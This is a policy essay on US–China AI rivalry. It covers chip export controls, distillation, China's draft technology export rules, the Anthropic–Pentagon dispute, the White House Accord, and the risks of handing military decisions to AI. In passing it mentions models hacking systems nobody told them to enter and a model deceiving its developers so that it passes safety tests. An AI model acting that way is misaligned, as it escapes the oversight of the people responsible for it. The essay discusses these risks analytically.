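Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that China was not racing to AGI. Most influential policy advisers there doubted AGI was near, the leadership had not made it a national goal, and there was no sign of a huge state project. Triolo adds that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies working on civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, noting that neither country showed the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race.

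Their opponents often claim less than the word "race" suggests. Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that a competition for AI dominance is already under way and unavoidable. In his later essay, he calls China an "aggressive fast follower" and thinks neither country is likely to pull far ahead of the other. Anthropic says that the Communist Party is determined to make China the leading AI power and that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. That weakens Triolo's point, since a civilian company's model can have military users. But Anthropic also warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects the contest to continue.

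The best argument for expecting a race is that China's leaders could hide a programme from the public, or could quickly change their minds once they believed superintelligence was near. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. Some Chinese experts are already alarmed. After Anthropic announced Mythos, one cybersecurity analyst compared China to a swordsman facing a machine gun.

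American talk of a race could help cause one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown also suggests that trust is low. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the call as a bid to protect American companies' market dominance and noted that these companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

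Several kinds of evidence could help to show which view is right.

| Evidence | If China were racing | If adoption came first | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state gathers chips for a few enormous training projects | Chips go mostly to companies serving customers | No concerted move to centralise |
| Public money | Large budgets for AGI itself | Budgets for chips and industrial use | Mostly chips and industry |
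| Model releases | Developers keep their best models secret | Open release continues | Mixed |
| Researchers | Tight limits on travel and publication | Fairly free exchange | Official advice to AI leaders to avoid travel to the US |
| An American slowdown | China speeds up to take the lead | China keeps to its own plans | No slowdown large enough to tell |

Computing power is the best of these signs, because a huge training project needs chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Public plans are weaker evidence, since a government wouldn't advertise a secret programme. Closed models are ambiguous. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models to themselves, but they may be doing so because they need the revenue. Moonshot also still published K3. Travel advice is ambiguous as well, because it can protect ordinary trade secrets as well as work on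 superintelligence.

On this evidence, the Chinese government is probably not racing to superintelligence, although some Chinese companies are trying to build it with much less money than their American competitors. Still, if China stays four to nine months behind, it could reach superintelligence soon after the United States without its government deciding to race. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new ideas to copy and fewer strong models to distill, but they could continue their own research.

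## Restricting chips, models and technical knowledge

The United States has also tried to slow Chinese developers directly by withholding things they need to build frontier models. Strategists call this denial. It works best on goods that few companies make and buyers can't easily replace, such as advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC makes them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, can build the machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits.

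Much of this supply chain is outside the United States, but American law still reaches it. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a foreign factory needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software. Models and ideas are harder to withhold because they are very easy to copy.

| What a rival needs | How others can withhold it | How the rival may still get it |
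|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Export licences, matched by allied governments | Stockpiles, older machines, domestic suppliers |
| Chips | Export licences | Smuggling, weaker domestic chips |
| Computing time | Licences for data centres that serve the rival | Front companies, many small rentals |
| Answers from a model | Refusing customers from some countries | Proxy accounts, distillation |
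| The model itself | Security against theft | Spies, open-weight release |
| Research ideas | Secrecy, limits on takeovers and hiring | Published papers, staff who change jobs |

A company can use a gap in one restriction to make up for another. If it can't buy chips, it can rent them, and if it can't rent enough, it can train its model on the answers of a stronger model.

### American chip rules since 2022

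The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, so it could still sell them to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023, the Commerce Department closed this gap by basing the limit mainly on processing power.

US export rules limit chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main TPP limit for sales to China without a licence is 4,800.

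In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also added a control on the trained parameters, or weights, of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump's policy has gone back and forth. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules, and in July it reversed that decision. In December he agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. A year later the H200 is still the best chip that the US government licenses for sale to China, but Chinese companies have ordered few.

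Beijing is probably part of the reason for the weak orders. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and purchases from Nvidia take business from Huawei. Buyers may also doubt that Washington will keep allowing the sales. The weak orders suggest that China's chip shortage is now partly self-imposed. They also undercut the argument that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology.

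### Rented computing abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often use the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that export controls on physical goods let China "access our tech through the cloud" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). His bill to cover remote access has passed the House.

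The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. A criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, so enforcement can take longer than the time by which the United States leads China in AI.

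On November 16, 2026, the US government issued a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world that they know will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already give such companies that much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

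The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a large frontier training run. The rule therefore allows small projects but blocks a frontier training run at any one site. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the chips between networked buildings, because linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, which would be enough for many experiments.

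Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt, which could become a loophole because the same chips can run a shop's recommendations and train a language model.

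The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Preventing a foreign company from copying a closed American model is now mainly the job of the model's developer.

### Distillation

A Chinese developer can learn from an American model without stealing its weights. In a process called distillation, it can send the model a large number of questions, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. It needs only a customer's access to do this. If the answers show the reasoning steps, its model can learn methods as well as facts. American companies also use distillation, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

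In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They are accused of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

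Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

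The numbers in the advisory fit the second view better. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. Distilled answers can't replace the huge first stage of training, which gives a model most of its general knowledge. But a token of expert reasoning is far more useful than a token of ordinary web text, especially in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to solve hard problems. The agencies may also have seen company records that outsiders haven't. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, and the advisory's token count is a poor substitute.

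Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, because a developer can distill only models that it can use. American companies could slow distillation by keeping their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview, but they would lose the income from selling those models, which helps pay for the next ones.

### China's draft export controls

China has begun to guard its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three are in AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or come under foreign control.

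The draft would ban exports of AI for writing and altering malicious code, of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of high-performing agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Exporting many other technologies would require a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the additions include techniques for designing stacked AI chips.

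According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all meet the parameter threshold. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

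The draft would hardly affect most of these models, because it exempts technology that is already public. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is fully closed. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry had promised nearly automatic licences for new open-weight releases. The ministry also said the controls were not aimed at any country.

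The rules look better suited to stopping foreign takeovers. Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and they had done so by August. Rong says the case pushed Beijing towards the new controls, which would make a similar sale harder from the start.

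Beijing may also restrict open release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A podcast by the research firm Trivium China noted at the time that Washington was moving to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. If China closed its best models, fewer criminals could run them without safeguards, but foreign governments would find it harder to judge how advanced the models were.

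### How much time a compute shortage buys

Chip controls limit how much compute a rival has, but the amount it needs keeps falling. As developers find better algorithms, they can match an older model with less training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a rival with a fraction f of the leader's compute can match today's frontier after t years:

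t = log(1/f) / log(g)

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a rival held to a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current capabilities in log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. But the leader's algorithms also become ten times more efficient in that time, so the rival is as far behind as before. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for as long as the gap in compute lasts, but they only postpone the date when a rival can build a particular dangerous system.

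The formula assumes that the rival gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If the rival instead had to find them all itself, it would take about four years to reach today's frontier. This assumes that the rival has as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute, and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute, as in Cotra's estimate. The rival would then make discoveries at √0.1, or 32%, of the leader's rate.

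| Rival's share of the leader's compute | With all the leader's algorithms | With only its own algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 11 months | 24 months |
| One tenth | 15 months | 49 months |
| One twentieth | 20 months | 90 months |

Cutting a rival's compute from a tenth to a twentieth of the leader's gains the leader only five months if ideas spread freely. Keeping ideas secret would gain almost three years with no further cut in chips. No country could keep all its ideas secret, since researchers publish, change jobs and talk to each other, but chip controls work much better when ideas spread slowly.

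Both countries also add compute every year. If each doubles its supply annually and algorithms improve sixfold, the combined growth is twelvefold. China, which is estimated to have between a fifth and a ninth of American compute, would then trail by about eight to 11 months. Its actual lag is somewhat shorter, at four to nine months. Distillation may explain part of the difference. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in national totals.

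Chip controls at today's level probably can't keep a large Chinese company from carrying out a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 H200s could do this in three months, running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost just under $1 billion, about a twentieth of what Alibaba has promised to spend each year on cloud computing and AI. The controls can still leave the company with less compute for the experiments before the training run and for running the model afterwards.

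If AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, the 15 months shrink to about five. The leader would make as much progress in those five months as it now makes in 15, but its government would have much less time to pass laws or negotiate.

### The case for the controls

Defenders of the controls can point out that American companies still lead after four years of restrictions, and AsiaOne credits the chip controls with helping them stay ahead. Chinese developers themselves complain about a lack of compute.

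Nobody knows how far ahead the United States would be without the controls, but a rough calculation suggests the size of their effect. Suppose the controls have cut China's compute from a third of the American total to a seventh. With twelvefold growth each year, that would add log(7/3) / log 12 years to China's lag, or about four months. The gain is small, but it could be around half of the present lead.

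Chip controls could matter more in future if, as Parrack expects, chips increasingly replace researchers and other workers. Compute is also the easiest AI input to restrict, because it consists of physical goods from a handful of suppliers. A hardware lead gives American developers time for safety work, although the chip rules don't require them to use it that way.

### The case against them

Paul Triolo argues that the chip controls deprive US companies of a large market, encourage China to build its own industry and make it harder to cooperate on the dangers of AI. The lost sales are the most certain of these harms. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia is likely to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips.

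The restrictions are pushing China towards self-sufficiency, but slowly. China's large chip programmes began before the controls, and the Hudson Institute expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei to grow until at least 2027. But in the long run, each restriction gives China more reason to develop its own machines and designs, and once those were good enough, the US would have little left to withhold.

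Much of the disagreement therefore depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is three years away, the United States benefits from the controls before China can replace what it has lost. If it is 20 years away, the main result could be a Chinese chip industry that no foreign government can influence. If the controls ended soon after China caught up in chips, they would still have given the United States some time, but American companies would have lost customers they might never win back.

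Some evidence supports Triolo's point about cooperation. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the administration itself thought it had to choose between enforcing the rules and keeping relations calm.

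But chip controls haven't prevented talks between the US and China. In September 2026, four years after the controls began, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. When China's commerce ministry announced its own controls a month later, it offered to work with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI and on loss of control. Both governments seem able to cooperate on narrow dangers while restricting each other's access to technology.

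A deal to limit the most advanced AI would be harder, because a freeze at current levels would keep China behind. Chinese leaders may also see little point in agreeing to limits while Washington is trying to hold them back anyway. American negotiators could use the chip controls as a bargaining tool by offering to relax them in return. But once Nvidia has delivered the chips, Washington can't easily take them back if China breaks its promise.

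## Who commands advanced AI: governments and the companies that build it

If the US government promised China that it would limit America's most advanced AI, it could keep the promise only if Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and their competitors cooperated. These companies own the systems, employ most of the people who understand them, and are the first to learn what a new model can do. The government has the courts, the armed forces, the duty to protect the country and the power to sign treaties.

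Governments had more control over earlier technologies because they paid for much of the work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. When officials haven't paid for a project, they can't demand to see the results as a funder could, so they have to ask or find a law that compels the company to answer.

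The companies also make decisions once made by governments. In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, and so which ones could use it to repair their software before tools with similar hacking abilities spread. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

### Five ways to divide control

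Somebody has to decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, what people may use it for and when to shut it down. Governments and companies could divide those decisions in several ways.

| Arrangement | Training | Release | Use | Shutdown | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Company, within legal limits | Company, perhaps after a required test | Law, plus the company's own terms | Company, or a regulator with legal authority | Regulators know too little and act too late |
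| Voluntary commitments | Company | Company | Company, within general law | Company | Companies drop promises that become costly |
| Procurement contract | Company | Company | Terms agreed with the government | Either side can end the contract | Each side uses the contract to coerce the other |
| Public–private consortium | Joint board | Joint board | Joint board | Whoever the agreement names | Partners protect each other from outside scrutiny |
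| Nationalised project | Government | Government | Government | Government | A few officials gain unchecked power |

Ordinary regulation keeps the state and the companies separate, but regulators often depend on the people they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators may depend on companies even more, because frontier models change within months, while aircraft change over decades.

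### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the department asked for terms permitting "all lawful uses".

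The dispute grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

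On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused. Trump and Hegseth then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier that might, for example, spy or commit sabotage.

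Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it due process. MeriTalk notes that she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version for ever.

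An important difference between AI and most weapons is that the buyer continues to depend on the developer. An army that buys a tank can train its own mechanics, but an army that buys access to a model relies on the developer to improve it and to decide what it refuses to do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

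The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company shouldn't have a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to let the department buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The lawfulness of an operation is also less reassuring than it seems, because Congress wrote many of the relevant laws before AI could easily search and combine large amounts of data. Agencies can already buy some personal data without a warrant, and a capable model could turn that data into detailed profiles of millions of people.

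The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. This took about two months longer than planned because the model was part of several systems. The department has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the customer, so a company's limits on military use may have little effect unless its competitors insist on them too.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured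 the executive in three major cases since 2018. But judges may hesitate to interfere in wartime. In April the panel refused to suspend the exclusion partly because the country was in an active military conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts.

### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies.

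*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page document. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems that nobody told them to enter. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

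The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
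| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

None of this is enforceable under the Accord, which Trump called morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since the Accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The January board meeting is only a goal, and the Accord creates no regulator to decide whether the companies' standards are good enough.

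Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the problem is real because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one. Congress faced the same problem with financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year it created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but no such board inspects AI auditors.

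The Accord is still more useful than a general promise of safety, because outsiders will be able to ask in February whether each company has done five specific things. Its text also allows for the commitments to become law later.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, has meanwhile needed Anthropic's cooperation. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used online and told the government. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause this research. Any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

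*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that private talks began in the summer and that Google had also reported some progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint reply on December 5 that did not mention a request to pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making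 similar discoveries, which looks like a polite argument against a long pause.

The NSA then disputed the reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The two detailed accounts still make some kind of request seem likely, but its exact terms are unclear.

The NSA had a good reason to act, since a published attack could expose bank transfers and private messages before anyone had replaced the old encryption. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than the public would. Companies that report their findings only to the NSA have to trust it to balance those two jobs.

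VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. If he is right, the government has privately been running a stricter review than the voluntary one Trump publicly called off in May. Secret review can stop a dangerous release without attackers learning what to look for. But without published criteria or an appeal, officials could delay a company's release because they dislike its politics, and competitors couldn't tell whether they were being treated equally.

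American law already lets the government keep a technical discovery secret while giving its owner some protection. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor not to disclose the contents of a patent application. In peacetime it has to renew the order every year, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. Under a similar law for AI, the government could publish the procedure and keep the findings secret.

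### A consortium or a national project

A consortium would give the government a part in the companies' decisions before they finished a model. The nearest American example is the Genesis Mission, an executive order that directs the Energy Department and science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that officials met 24 technology companies in December 2025 to coordinate it. But the order covers the use of AI for science and doesn't give a joint board control over frontier training.

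Proposals for a new Manhattan Project often involve less state ownership than the name suggests. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, with priority for the supplies they need. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028 but thought the companies' role might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin in defence.

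The original Manhattan Project also relied on private organisations. The army was in charge, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. Plutonium had no ordinary customers, whereas a frontier model may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces at once. A government that took over the model's developer would therefore have to run a huge business or cut off those customers.

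A president probably couldn't do this alone. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

Nationalisation would have some advantages. A single project could end the race between American companies, pool their safety research and guard the models more closely against spies. It would also let the government stop development quickly, which would make an agreement with China easier to carry out.

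But the government would then be supervising itself. Secrecy could keep out independent safety researchers, and the officials in command could use the system against their political opponents. China might also see a single, secret project as a bid for dominance. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with enough technical staff to test the top models, so an intelligence agency could gain much of the power. For now these dangers seem to outweigh the benefits, especially since the government could get better security and more information through regulation and contracts.

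### How the Chinese party-state directs its companies

Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology companies. The party sets long-term strategy and uses a policy called military-civil fusion to move technology such as AI from companies to the armed forces. He considers this stable relationship one of China's advantages.

The Party supervises internet policy through its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission's office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of chatbots. Other ministries handle industrial plans, science and exports. Since 2023, a Central Science and Technology Commission has coordinated research policy for the Party.

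Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model with at least 1,000 random questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services.

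The state also controls companies in less formal ways. Party committees operate inside large private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Regulators can also act suddenly. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant's share sale of about $37 billion two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2026 they made Meta and Manus undo their deal.

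This control is weaker over superintelligence. The 2023 rules cover services for the public and exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a powerful model without registering it under them. The required tests mainly cover political and other harmful content, so a model that can deceive its developers could still pass. Beijing also can't recall an open-weight model once people abroad have copied it. Chinese companies have rented foreign computing power and bought smuggled chips, so officials may not always know how much computing power a company has.

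Fear of punishment can make it harder for the Chinese government to learn about problems. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later known as Covid-19. A Chinese AI company that discovered a dangerous failure might likewise hesitate to report it. Beijing can probably stop a company faster than Washington can, but it may not learn of a danger any sooner.

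### A working balance between state and company

Segal wants a productive and predictable balance of power between AI companies and the state, and thinks the United States doesn't have one. He recommends that Washington have strong relations with the companies and adopt rules that support innovation. If it oversteps or politicises the relationship, he expects slower progress at home and less trust in American AI abroad.

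Predictability would have helped in the Anthropic dispute, because both sides could have known the limits before the armed forces came to depend on Claude. But good relations don't determine who decides when a company and the government disagree, and officials who depend on a company's goodwill may regulate it too gently.

Congress could give the government and the companies narrower roles. It could decide which military and surveillance uses are lawful, and let companies decline a contract with no penalty beyond losing that business. It could require developers to report dangerous abilities in unreleased models to technically qualified officials, who would have to follow published criteria and deadlines. It could also make the Accord's audits compulsory, with the government approving the auditors and receiving their reports.

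An emergency would require faster action, but none of the three American cases established who could order a company to stop a training run or shut down a running model. The rules for foreign intelligence surveillance offer one possible pattern. They let the attorney general approve urgent surveillance but require an application to a court within seven days. A named official could have similar power to halt an AI system for a few days, and a judge would decide on any extension. The government would need enough technical staff to use that power well. It could also use the power to enforce a pause agreed with China.

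## Handing government and military decisions to AI

An official can use the power to halt an AI system only if the government still works without that system. Governments are more likely to give up control one task at a time than in a single decision. They usually hand over a task because AI does it faster or better, and each step makes the next one seem smaller.

### From advice to action

At first, AI only supplies information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. AI could improve how these systems process and present sensor data. The gain is large because no staff could study every satellite image or intercepted message. People still judge what the information means and can check the original data. But the AI selects what reaches them, and officials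 can't easily notice when a report is missing.

Next, AI recommends what to do. It can compare thousands of options in the time a staff officer takes to write up one. A person still signs the order and is responsible for it, but people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the officer on duty catches 95% of false alarms. On average, one gets past the officer every 200 years. If the official procedure stays the same but the officer learns to trust the system and catches only half, one gets through every 20 years.

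At the third step, AI acts unless somebody stops it. This saves the time people take to approve each action, which can be essential against incoming missiles. But a veto does little good if people have no time to use it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified both aircraft as missiles, and the crews had little time to question it. It also becomes less clear who is responsible, because a crew can be blamed for failing to overrule a machine it had good reason to trust.

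Finally, AI acts alone, which lets it work at full speed and carry on when an enemy cuts its communications. People can only set the rules beforehand and repair the damage afterwards. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how that can go wrong even with simple software. From 2015 the government used automated income comparisons to demand money from welfare recipients, and largely removed the staff who had checked each case. By the time the scheme stopped in 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Many couldn't find out how it had calculated their debt. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* warns that AI could make power "illegible to the public" in this way unless federal law prevents it.

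The Australian government could refund the money, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. Even reversible decisions become harder to undo once the staff who used to make them have left or forgotten how to make them.

### Keeping up with a faster rival

Two rival countries may both let AI control their cyber responses, even though each would prefer to keep people in charge. Suppose one country's defenders need ten minutes to approve a response, and its rival's AI can do serious damage in three. The country therefore lets its own AI respond unless somebody objects, and the rival's approvals become too slow as well. Both may end up with systems that attack and counterattack before anyone has understood the first alarm.

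A government might also delegate to make a threat more convincing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. If a machine controls the launch, an opponent can't hope that a president will lose their nerve. Reduced human control would also make a mistaken launch harder to stop.

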